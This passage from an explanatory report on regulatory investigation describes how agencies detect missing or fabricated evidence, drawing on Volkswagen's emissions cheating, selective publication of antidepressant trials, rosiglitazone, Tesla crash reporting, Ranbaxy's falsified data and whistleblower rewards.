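At $69,000, the West Virginia study was very cheap for what it led to, since Volkswagen's criminal fine alone was $2.8 billion. But the university had originally proposed a budget of about $194,000, and the study relied on CARB's laboratory and found only a discrepancy in two models. CARB then spent over a year on questions and tests. In its November 2015 letter about the larger engines, CARB complained that screening more cars would take substantial resources, and it offered to give credit in later enforcement for any information that reduced this work.

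The delay was probably a bigger drawback than the expense. The researchers tested the cars between March and May 2013, and Volkswagen admitted the defeat device in September 2015. Regulators could shorten the delay by routinely testing a few cars of every popular model on the road, which would have given CARB a discrepancy to investigate years earlier. But they can't run every test on every model, and an agency with little money might do best to concentrate on cars whose makers would save most by cheating.

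### When a gap is legitimate

Some gaps are lawful, because US rules allow a feature to weaken emission controls if the engine needs it to start or if it protects the vehicle against damage or accident. These exceptions are sensible, since some controls could otherwise destroy the engine in freezing weather. But firms can also cite them to defend software that mainly saves money.

European courts have narrowed that excuse. In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a carmaker could not justify a defeat device by arguing that it kept the engine from ageing or clogging up. Only a risk of sudden and exceptional damage could justify one. In July 2022 the court considered an update that Volkswagen had installed in Europe to remove the original cheat. Even with the update, the cars cleaned their exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius and below an altitude of 1,000 metres.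 The court held that a device was unlawful if it would have to operate for most of the year in normal driving.

These rulings make the examiner's job easier because the agency can show that a feature is illegal without proving that the car detects a test. It can measure emissions at 10 degrees, an ordinary temperature in much of Europe, and ask what sudden damage the carmaker was trying to prevent. Proving that individuals are guilty takes much longer. A court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025, almost ten years after the company confessed.

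The EU has also made road tests routine. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a road test with portable equipment, though at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The tester has some choice of route, but the rules set boundaries for temperature, altitude and driving style, and a carmaker that knows these boundaries can still design software around them. Since September 2020, EU countries have also had to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one check for every 40,000 new registrations.

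The next set of rules, Euro 7, became law in 2024 and applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026. It requires cars to monitor their own emissions throughout their lives, which could reveal a discrepancy in thousands of cars without anyone renting one to test. But the carmaker supplies both the sensors and the software that interprets their readings, so authorities will still need their own analysers to check the results.

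## Checking whether anything is missing from the file

An agency can rent a car and test it again, but it can't easily repeat a drug trial with 500 patients, and nobody can rerun a fatal crash. For trials and crashes, it has to rely on the studies and reports that firms send. Those may all be accurate while others are missing, and the agency won't find the missing ones by taking a closer look at the ones it has.

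Investigators can detect that something is missing from a file if they have a good list to check it against, preferably one that somebody else compiled or that the firm had to fill in before it knew the results. Medical researchers have taken this method furthest, largely because drug regulators hold unusually good lists.

### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must register with the agency the trials it plans to rely on. It must state in advance how it will measure success, then report the results on that basis and hand over the raw data. The FDA therefore learns about failed trials that doctors may not hear about, because doctors mostly learn about trials published in journals.

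Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's files to check which trials had been published in journals. They examined 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, with 12,564 patients in total, and noted whether the FDA had judged each trial a success on its planned main outcome. They then looked for a journal article that matched the trial's drug, doses, sample size, duration and lead investigator. If they found none, they asked the company whether the results had been published, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

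| FDA's judgement | Trials | Journal article agreed with the FDA | Journal article presented the trial as a success | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same 37) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) looked successful. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51 per cent).

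Counting articles would have revealed the 23 missing trials but not the 11 that were published as successes. To find those, Turner and colleagues had to compare the outcome each article highlighted with the main outcome the company had planned to measure. Nine of the 11 articles left out the failed main result, and the other two gave more prominence to a favourable one.

The gap also made the drugs seem to work better. The usual measure is an effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo (a dummy pill) divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.31 across all the trials and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The drugs still beat placebo across all the trials, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

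Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 trials that the FDA judged positive appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared accurately, six did not appear at all, and two appeared only in a combined article that presented the drug as effective. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11 per cent for the older drugs to 47 per cent. (The 11 per cent is 4 of 37, one more trial in each number than in the original study.)

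One article covered both trials, so anyone checking only whether an article existed would have counted both as published. Neither trial had succeeded by itself. The article pooled them and departed from the planned method of handling patients who dropped out, which produced a statistically significant result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the same two trials, the benefit was small and could easily have been due to chance. The article did report the individual failures, starting on the fifth page of its results.

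In the newer group, effect sizes were exaggerated by 0.05, half as much as before, and the exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They think new rules on registering trials probably played a major part in the improvement. But lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped, and four drugs of one type are a small sample.

### Germany's refusal to judge reboxetine

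The FDA had the full set of antidepressant trials all along, but Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) did not. *Finding studies on reboxetine* (Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser, 2010) explains that IQWiG is an independent foundation that assesses treatments for the committee that decides what statutory health insurance covers. Drug companies had no legal duty to give IQWiG their unpublished trials.

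IQWiG therefore set its own rules. It first asked each manufacturer for an overview of every trial it had sponsored, published or not, and then for full reports on the trials IQWiG selected, according to IQWiG's *Bupropion, mirtazapine, and reboxetine in depression* (2009). The manufacturer also had to agree to let IQWiG publish the data. Asking for the overview first was sensible because a firm that sends reports before committing to a list of its trials can choose which reports to send.

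Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant reboxetine, refused to provide a complete list of trials. IQWiG's staff found no reboxetine trials in public registries or on the websites of the European and US drug regulators. But review articles mentioned trials that no journal had published in full. The staff followed up such references and established that at least 16 trials existed, with about 4,600 patients. They had usable data on roughly 1,600 of those patients.

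IQWiG had only a third of the evidence on Pfizer's drug reboxetine, and that third seemed to show a benefit. Rather than assess the drug on that evidence, IQWiG announced in June 2009 that no meaningful assessment was possible and publicly accused Pfizer of concealing data (IQWiG, *Pfizer conceals study data*, 2009). Pfizer then supplied most of the missing data, and IQWiG finished its report in November. It found no proof that reboxetine helped patients, apart from indications of benefit in two specific situations. It did find proof that more patients on reboxetine stopped treatment because of side effects.

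*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) gives the detailed results. It covers 13 trials of short-term treatment with 4,098 patients, and data on 74 per cent of those patients had never been published. Seven of the trials compared remission rates (near-disappearance of symptoms) on reboxetine and placebo, but only one of these had been properly published in a journal. In that trial, 60 of 126 patients on reboxetine reached remission, compared with 34 of 128 on placebo.

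The odds of remission were therefore 60 to 66 on reboxetine and 34 to 94 on placebo, an odds ratio of 2.51. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Across all seven trials the ratio was 1.17, and its uncertainty range included 1. Dividing 2.51 by 1.17 gives about 2.15, which is why Eyding and colleagues said the published evidence overstated the benefit by up to 115 per cent. Reboxetine also did worse than the most commonly prescribed type of antidepressant.

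British and European regulators reviewed the drug again and reached a different conclusion. Eyding and colleagues had left a small hospital trial out of one of their main calculations because its result was so unlike the others. In that trial, 20 of 27 patients responded to reboxetine and only 5 of 25 to placebo. According to *Reboxetine* (2011), an article in the UK's official drug-safety bulletin, the regulators did not think an unusual result was a good enough reason to exclude the trial. When they added it and other early trials, the odds ratio for response was 1.47, which was unlikely to be due to chance. They thought reboxetine might work better in severely depressed hospital patients.

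The completeness check let both sides name the trials they were arguing about. This made their disagreement over whether reboxetine works much easier to examine, but did not settle it. In Germany, the committee decided in September 2010 to stop reimbursing the drug.

The manufacturer of mirtazapine, another antidepressant, also released data only after IQWiG's preliminary report. This time, the full evidence proved that patients did better on the drug than on placebo, according to IQWiG's *Antidepressants* (2009). A regulator that had treated the missing trials as proof that the drug failed would have been wrong. Refusing to reach a verdict delayed the assessment by five months, but it put the burden of disclosure on the companies and spared IQWiG from guessing what they were withholding.

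### How a lawsuit over one drug exposed another

A list can also be useful for a purpose it wasn't made for. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. The FDA had not approved it for children, but doctors could prescribe it to them, and US sales for children with mood disorders were about $55 million in 2002.

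GSK had run three placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine in depressed children and teenagers. According to the New York Attorney General's *Complaint*, the drug did no better than placebo in studies 377 and 701. In study 329, it did no better than placebo on either main measure but did better on three of five secondary ones. An internal document from 1998, when GSK had results from 329 and 377, set the aim to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and recommended a full article on 329. Only study 329 appeared in a journal, although GSK presented some of the 377 results at a medical convention.

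Spitzer accused GSK of deceiving doctors, not the FDA. GSK had sent the FDA the reports on all three trials in 2002, as part of an application to treat a different condition, and later sent them to regulators abroad. A GSK spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data it was accused of hiding, through posters, letters to doctors and meetings, and was settling to avoid a long and expensive court case. GSK did send letters to doctors, but the complaint alleges that those from 2001 and 2003 did not mention study 701.

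GSK settled in August 2004. It paid $2.5 million, a small fraction of one year's sales to these patients, and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. For all its drugs, it had to include every trial completed after 27 December 2000, but older trials only if they were "likely to be material to a physician's medical judgment", according to the court order quoted in Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*. GSK itself decided which older trials met that test, so the online list of those trials was not independent of the company.

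The first results GSK posted, on 1 September, were for a diabetes drug rather than an antidepressant. They came from 65 trials of rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. Thirty employees spent a month preparing them.

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, began to worry about rosiglitazone two years later. His *Oral Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* describes two large trials, published in late 2006, that both showed slightly more heart attacks on the drug. One had 15 heart attacks on the drug and 9 in the comparison group. Neither trial's difference was statistically significant, and the combined result was not quite significant either. Nissen found five older trials on the FDA's website, which pointed the same way but were still too few. In late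 April 2007 he discovered GSK's register.

*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials, 35 of them found through the register. Of those 35, 26 had never appeared in a journal. The odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on rosiglitazone than on other treatments or placebo, with a plausible range of 3 to 98 per cent. If the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100.

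An investigator who obtains a complete file can still get the wrong answer from it. Adding up the patients across all the rosiglitazone trials would have hidden the problem. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55 per cent) and 72 among 12,283 others (0.59 per cent). But some trials had far more patients in one group than the other. One of the large ones gave rosiglitazone to 1,456 people and other drugs to 2,895, so it probably added more heart attacks to the comparison side. Nissen and Wolski avoided this by comparing the groups within each trial before combining the results.

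The analysis caused sales of rosiglitazone to fall sharply and led the FDA to strengthen its warnings. GSK said publicly that Nissen had relied on incomplete evidence, but one of its own statisticians saw no statistical reason to disregard the findings, and its head of research wrote that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached comparable estimates. Both internal statements come from a congressional investigation described in Star-Bulletin's *A face-off on the safety of a drug for diabetes* (2010).

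The register allowed an outsider to do the calculation and publish it, but the first results had been online for more than two and a half years before Nissen found the website. GSK and the FDA could have worked out the same result without the register, since both had more detailed data on the same trials.

The danger of rosiglitazone remained in dispute. Nissen and Wolski warned that a few reclassified heart attacks could change their result. In a later trial designed to measure the heart risk, patients on the drug had 11 per cent more heart problems, but the investigators could not rule out chance. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

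### Registries, study reports and patient records

GSK's register contained results, but a completeness check requires only an early record of each trial and what it is meant to measure. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it until leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would not publish unregistered trials. In 2005, registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

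Once a regulator knows that a trial exists, it can ask for increasingly detailed records, and each can reveal omissions that the previous one did not show.

| Record | What it adds | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The trial's existence and planned main outcome | The results |
| Results summary | Main outcomes and totals for side effects | How staff classified events, and which patients had them |
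| Clinical study report | A long account of methods, analyses and results, in a standard format | Some details of individual patients |
| Patient-level data | A separate record for each participant, often with dates | Anything staff never recorded |

The paroxetine trials show why the lower rows are worth checking. GSK's staff coded suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", the same term they used for crying and mood swings. A table could therefore state correctly that 6.5 per cent of the patients on paroxetine in study 329 had emotional lability, against 1.1 per cent on placebo, and few readers would guess that the term included suicidal thoughts and acts. In an extension of that study, GSK recorded emotional lability in four patients on paroxetine, and only someone with the individual cases could see that three of them had taken intentional overdoses.

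Nissen and Wolski had the same difficulty with their summaries. They could not tell whether a patient who had a heart attack also died, or how long after starting the drug each event happened. In 2020 other researchers obtained patient-level data for 33 of GSK's rosiglitazone trials. According to the BMJ, these data produced higher estimates of heart-attack risk than analyses that also included trials with only summaries.

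Patient-level data takes much longer to analyse and requires privacy protections, so an agency would not want it for every trial. It could use the registry to find missing trials, study reports to check that the main outcome had not changed, and patient records to check classifications that look odd.

All this depends on companies obeying the rules, and the evidence on whether they do is discouraging, though some years old. In 2022 Turner and colleagues cited research which found that very few depression trials were properly registered and reported, even several years after this became mandatory. Many journals that claimed to require registration were still publishing unregistered trials, and US authorities had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. The rules have since become stricter. Since January 2025 every ongoing drug trial in the EU has had to be in a single public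 database, and in April 2026 Britain made it a legal duty to register trials and publish their results. It is too early to assume that companies' behaviour has improved as much.

Registries are also weakest for old products. Most of the reboxetine trials finished before registration was mandatory, so IQWiG's search of the registries found nothing. For such products, investigators need other lists of trials. Researchers have used the records of funders and of ethics committees, which approve trials before they start.

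### How many items an investigator needs to know about

A regulator rarely has a complete list like the FDA's. It may have learned of only a few dozen incidents from complaints or police reports, when the firm should have declared hundreds. A short calculation shows whether those few dozen are enough to detect omissions.

Suppose a firm leaves out a share *f* of its incidents and the regulator independently knows of *n* of them. If the firm is no more likely to declare these than any others, each has a 1 − *f* chance of being in the file. The chance that all of them are there is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one omission is

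1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the firm omits 5 per cent of incidents from the file and the regulator knows of 60 incidents, the chance that all 60 are in the file is 0.95^60, or about 0.05. The regulator therefore has roughly a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

| Share the firm omits | Regulator knows of 20 | Regulator knows of 60 | Regulator knows of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 18% | 45% | 95% |
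| 5 per cent | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 per cent | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, if a fraction *f* of incidents is missing from the file, a checker who knows of about 3 ÷ *f* incidents, picked at random, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Large omissions are therefore easy to catch. Journals never published 31 per cent of the 74 older antidepressant trials, so someone who knew of eight, picked at random, would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unpublished.

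Small omissions are much harder to detect, so a clean result does not prove that the file is complete. If all 60 known incidents are in the file, the regulator can be fairly confident that the firm is not leaving out much more than 5 per cent of its incidents. But a firm that omits 1 per cent would pass the same check more than half the time, and that 1 per cent might include the worst incidents.

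The formula also fails if the firm can guess what the regulator knows, because it will be careful to declare incidents that were reported in the newspapers. It might omit 5 per cent of its incidents overall but only 1 per cent of those with press coverage. Checking 60 newspaper reports would then give the regulator a 45 per cent chance of finding an omission, instead of 95 per cent. If the firm declares every incident that outsiders could know about, the chance is zero.

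The regulator should therefore keep its list secret until the firm has answered, and include incidents that the firm is unlikely to know the regulator has on record, such as those from complaints made only to the regulator. It should check each apparent omission before accusing the firm, because the firm may have filed the incident under another date, or the incident may not meet the definition in the request. A single confirmed omission is enough to justify asking how the firm compiled its answer and whether the same fault affected other incidents.

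### Estimating what neither list contains

Two overlapping lists can also give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, release them and count how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose a firm declares 80 incidents and police files contain 50 that the firm should have declared, with 30 appearing in both. The firm has declared 30 of the 50 incidents in the police files, or 60 per cent. If it also declared 60 per cent of all the incidents that took place, its 80 are 60 per cent of the total, which must be about 133:

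80 × 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 133

The two lists together contain 100 different incidents (80 + 50 − 30), so about 33 of the estimated 133 are on neither list. The firm has failed to declare about 53, and the regulator can identify 20 of those from the police files.

This assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. But severe incidents tend to appear on both. The police and the firm will both hear about a death, while neither may hear about a scrape in a car park. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the firm seems to have declared a bigger share of its incidents than it has, and the estimate of the total is too low.

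Splitting the incidents by severity shows how large the error can be. Suppose the same lists break down like this:

| Type of incident | Firm's list | Police files | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30 | 30 | 25 | 36 |
| Minor | 50 | 20 | 5 | 200 |
| Both types, added together | 80 | 50 | 30 | 236 |

The estimate rises from 133 to 236 without any new incidents. Nearly all the missing incidents are minor, which may reassure a regulator that cares mainly about deaths. But the figure of 200 depends on five matches. Four matches would give 250 and six would give about 167, so the regulator should treat the figure as a reason to investigate, not as a count of offences.

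The estimate can also come out too high if clerks record different times for the same crash and the investigator fails to match the records, because the overlap then looks too small. A firm could also exploit the method by obtaining the police files first and declaring all 50 incidents in them. If it still sent 80 in total, the formula would give 80 × 50 ÷ 50 = 80, suggesting that nothing was missing. The police list must also be independent of the firm. After Cruise's 2023 crash, the police relied on a video that the company had supplied, and a list compiled from a firm's own notifications would not be independent either.

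### Matching Tesla's redacted reports to the news

These methods suit crash reporting because police and local newspapers keep their own records of serious crashes. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), journalists at Electrek began matching Tesla's reports under the Standing General Order to individual fatal crashes. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving.

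Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 of them, and redacts the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its reports. According to Lambert, GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with these systems than anyone else's, so the large number of reports doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous.

Even a redacted report gives the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of the incident. The journalists look for news of a fatal Tesla crash in that city and compare the time police gave with the time in the report. The reports use Coordinated Universal Time, so a crash in Phoenix at 8:40 p.m. on 31 May is recorded as 3:40 a.m. the next day. Someone who forgot to convert the time would look for the wrong crash, possibly in the wrong month. The journalists also check that the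 city, the vehicle and the death match before they conclude that the report and the news story describe the same crash.

A match shows the public what Tesla redacted, but it also shows that Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA. To look for omissions, an investigator has to start with a list of Tesla crashes from police and newspapers and look for any that Tesla didn't report. NHTSA did this on a small scale when it asked Tesla about the newspaper report of four deaths.

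Most crashes on such a list will have no report because none was required. Tesla has to report a crash only if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of it, and local newspapers usually describe these crashes as ordinary accidents. An unmatched crash is therefore a reason to ask Tesla whether the system was on, or to read the car's computer if police still have it. The crash should go into the two-list calculation only after someone has established that Tesla had to report it. Counting every fatal Tesla crash in the newspapers would make the company look far worse than the evidence justifies.

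NHTSA can't easily calculate how many reports to expect. Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to the agency that NHTSA does not require companies to say how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. With those figures, NHTSA could at least notice if one company's reports fell by half while its mileage stayed the same.

The same letter, which Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed, raises the problem of crashes that destroy a car's transmitter. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage to the communication system can prevent it from capturing some events. Citing the engineer Phil Koopman, the senators wrote that Tesla's automated system had reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes.

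These crashes reverse the usual pattern because they are severe enough that police files almost certainly include them, but they may be missing from Tesla's. If so, the two lists share fewer severe crashes than they would by chance, and the two-list method would overestimate the total. The regulator depends less on an estimate here, though, because it can get the records of these crashes from the police and ask Tesla about each one.

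NHTSA could also look for unreported crashes among cars that have stopped sending data. A car that transmits every day and then stops for good has probably been scrapped, sold abroad or badly damaged. Tesla could list such cars, and NHTSA could compare the list with police and insurance records of serious crashes. This would miss cars that rarely connected, and many of the listed cars would have stopped transmitting for innocent reasons, but it would find some of the violent crashes for which Tesla never received an automatic report.

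## Using inspections, insiders and internal investigations

A completeness check works only for events that left a trace outside the firm. If a technician tested a drug three months late or a manager ignored a warning, there may be no such trace. To learn about such events, a regulator has to inspect the site, hear from someone who works there or get the firm to investigate itself.

### Tracing a result back to its source

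A drug inspector often starts by tracing one figure in a company's application back to the original records. Suppose the company reports that a tablet kept 98 per cent of its strength after six months in storage. The inspector asks for the test report behind that figure, then the analyst's notebook and the instrument's output, and finally the log of when the sample entered and left storage. The dates, names and values should agree at every step. Attendance records can show whether the analyst was at work on the day of the test. The inspector should choose the figures on the spot so that the company can't alter the supporting records beforehand.

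In a letter to the chief executive of the generic drugmaker Ranbaxy, the FDA (2009) described large gaps it had found between reported results and source records at the company's factory in Paonta Sahib, India. Drug companies test stability by keeping samples at room temperature, or in harsher conditions that speed up ageing, and testing them at set intervals. In February 2006 inspectors found hundreds of these samples in refrigerators, where drugs generally deteriorate more slowly. The logbooks did not identify the samples or record how long they had been there. Ranbaxy later estimated that some had been refrigerated for up to 201 days. Its applications had described the planned storage temperatures but had not mentioned the refrigerators.

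Ranbaxy then checked its own data with the help of a consultant. For 129 of the refrigerated samples, all 171 test reports had wrong dates, and in 122 instances someone had copied a result incorrectly from the raw data. Ranbaxy had run some of its reported three-, six- and nine-month tests within a few days of each other. At another inspection, in March 2008, the FDA found manufacturing records with the signatures of employees who were not in the plant on the dates shown.

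The corrected results for the 129 samples were all within the permitted limits, so the errors did not prove that those drugs were substandard. But tests done on the wrong day, after months in a refrigerator, are poor evidence of their quality. In a separate application, Ranbaxy had reported that a batch passed when it contained too much of an impurity.

The FDA caught another omission by comparing what Ranbaxy had sent to two of the agency's offices. In July 2007, one office received corrected reports noting that samples of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, had been refrigerated for up to 116 days. In November, another office received corrected reports that covered the same batches but did not mention refrigeration.

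### The reports that Roche had not assessed

Inspectors can also examine how a firm decides what to report. In 2012 the UK's medicines regulator carried out a routine inspection of the Swiss drugmaker Roche's safety reporting. According to the European Medicines Agency (2012), Roche identified some 80,000 reports, including 15,161 of deaths, received through a programme that helped American patients get and pay for its medicines. Nobody had assessed whether these were suspected side effects that Roche had to report to European authorities.

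The problem was probably smaller than these figures suggest. The programme handled insurance payments and shipments, so it recorded every death, whatever the cause, and several of the drugs were for cancer. Doctors might already have reported some of the cases. Roche later gave a lower total, which regulators still had to verify. The inspectors also found problems with how Roche had handled about 23,000 suspected side effects and about 600 cases from clinical trials. These cases may have mattered more, since Roche had already classed them as suspected reactions.

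Regulators later found more unreported events but withdrew none of the products, according to RAPS (2013), a professional body for regulatory specialists. The European agency found no new safety problems as a result of the failures. It also opened a formal inquiry covering 19 medicines and sent its findings to the European Commission, according to its *Update on infringement procedure against Roche Registration Ltd*. Reuters (2014) reported that Roche could be fined up to 5 per cent of its annual EU turnover.

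None of this shows that Roche meant to hide anything. An official who read only the safety reports Roche submitted would have had little reason to ask about a programme that dealt with insurance and deliveries. An inspector can find such gaps by listing every channel through which the company receives bad news, including call centres, sales staff and repair shops, and then tracing a few items from each to see whether they reached the people who report to the regulator.

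### Looking for data that are too alike

No agency can inspect every laboratory, so agencies benefit from knowing which ones look suspicious. Generic drugmakers often pay a contract laboratory to show that their version of a drug enters the blood in the same way as the original. Volunteers take both versions, and the laboratory measures the drug's concentration in their blood at fixed times, which gives a curve for each volunteer and version. People absorb drugs differently, so almost identical curves from two volunteers are a sign that someone may have copied the data.

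The FDA can use software to look for such matches. A study of 40 volunteers produces 80 curves and therefore 3,160 pairs (80 × 79 ÷ 2). Some pairs will look alike by chance, so analysts need to know how many close matches a genuine study of that size normally has. In September 2021, after inspections and analyses of submitted data, the FDA told drug companies that it would not accept studies by two Indian contract laboratories, Panexcell and Synchron. The companies had to repeat the studies elsewhere.

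People can also notice such patterns without software. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes how World Health Organization inspectors found identical results for different patients at Vimta, a laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. Vimta's technical director said that the laboratory had carried out the studies as required, and that they were not meant for submission outside India. Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's US office, became suspicious when the curves for two of the company's drugs exactly matched those for the brand-name versions. She asked repeatedly for the underlying data but never received it.

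This kind of screening finds copied or invented data more easily than omitted data. A laboratory that tested 60 real volunteers and dropped the 20 with the worst results would submit 80 genuine curves, two for each remaining volunteer, with no suspicious matches. To catch the omission, an inspector needs the list of everyone who enrolled.

### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy employee, had told the FDA inspectors who went to Paonta Sahib in 2006 where to look. In August 2004 Ranbaxy's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, had asked Thakur to find out how reliable the company's test data were. Thakur's staff compared Ranbaxy's manufacturing records with what the company had told regulators around the world.

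Within ten days, they had enough for a preliminary report. Ranbaxy had submitted data that it had made up or taken from other products or countries. It had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Ranbaxy had invented much of the false data, but it had also presented its best results from one market as results for another.

In late 2004, Kumar told a board committee that fabricated data affected more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He resigned within two days because the directors did not support his plan to tell regulators and withdraw the affected drugs. Thakur left in April 2005, after Ranbaxy accused him of viewing pornography at work. He says the company's IT department planted the evidence.

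| Date | What happened | Time since Thakur's first email |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur wrote to regulators under a false name | |
| October 2005 | FDA officials requested urgent inspections | 2 months |
| February 2006 | Inspectors spent five days at Paonta Sahib | 6 months |
| February 2007 | Federal agents searched Ranbaxy's US headquarters | 1 year 6 months |
| September 2008 | The FDA restricted imports of 30 products | 3 years 1 month |
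| January 2012 | The Justice Department filed a consent decree | 6 years 5 months |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty | 7 years 9 months |

Thakur's first email, in which he posed as a company scientist with poor English, got no reply. He reached the FDA's investigators only after writing to its commissioner. Ten days after they spoke to him, the agency approved another of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. An official told him that only proof of fraud could reverse the decision.

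The FDA did believe Thakur, though. In its request for inspections, it advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because he had said that Ranbaxy fabricated documents overnight. The agency then gave the company almost three months' notice, as was standard for foreign inspections. In January 2006 Thakur warned that senior managers were "camped out" at the plants producing paperwork. The inspectors still found the refrigerators and learned that staff routinely threw away raw data.

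The FDA had inspected the same plant in December 2004, without a tip, and found nothing wrong. This comparison is good but imperfect evidence that Thakur's information helped. Ranbaxy was moving production for the US market to Paonta Sahib from a more troubled factory around that time, so the two teams may not have seen the same operation. Surprise visits would have helped too, and in May 2025 the FDA said it would make more of them abroad.

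Thakur's information was not enough to convict Ranbaxy. Many of his most striking findings concerned Brazil, India and other markets outside the United States, and the FDA needed proof about the company's American applications. It got some from the samples and logbooks at Paonta Sahib and more from Ranbaxy's corrections. It also tested Sotret, the company's acne drug, which deteriorated well before its expiry date. These steps took years, and Eban found that 11 of the 30 products the FDA restricted in 2008 had received approval after Thakur first contacted the agency. The FDA maintains that it acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

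Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, including four of knowingly making false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013). Prosecutors charged no executives. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) divides the settlement into $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims.

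### Rewards, retaliation and promises of silence

Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21 per cent of the federal government's share of the civil settlement. He qualified under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the US government and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15 to 25 per cent if the government joins the case.

The money doesn't explain why he came forward. He did not find a lawyer or file his lawsuit until 2007, almost two years after his first email, and he told Eban that he had not known what a whistleblower was. But the prospect of a reward can pay for a lawyer, which matters in a case that lasts eight years.

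The False Claims Act mainly helps where the government has lost money, for example by paying for bad drugs. A carmaker that misleads NHTSA usually hasn't sold the agency anything, so Congress created a separate scheme for the car industry. An employee or contractor can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer.

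*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of the cases to light, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, 7 per cent. In health care, where whistleblowers can often receive rewards under the False Claims Act, the employees' share was 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

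This suggests rewards work, although health-care staff may be better placed to see fraud. The figures also cover only frauds that became public, and they don't measure the share of tips that lead to a successful case, which is probably small. An employee may misunderstand what he saw, bear a grudge or hope for a payment, so an agency has to check a tip against records before acting on it. The account of the Volkswagen employee who abandoned his script in 2015 was unusually easy to check because CARB already had the test results he was explaining.

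Retaliation deters many people who could help. After leaving Ranbaxy, Thakur feared for his family's safety and paid for a guard outside his home day and night. The False Claims Act entitles a worker to his old job and double back pay if his employer punishes him for reporting, but that would have been little use to someone in India who feared violence. Keeping the source's name secret is better protection. An inspector can give the name away by going straight to a document that only three people knew about, so it is safer to ask for it along with twenty others.

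Confidentiality agreements can also stop people from talking, even when a court would not enforce them. Since 2016 US law has protected people who reveal a trade secret to officials in confidence when reporting a suspected crime, but an employee who has just signed a strict agreement may not know that. The SEC forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report to it. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC had no evidence that the warning had silenced anyone. A regulator can look for such terms early in a case by asking for the firm's standard employment and severance agreements, and it can tell staff in writing that they are free to speak.

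### An investigation that the firm pays for

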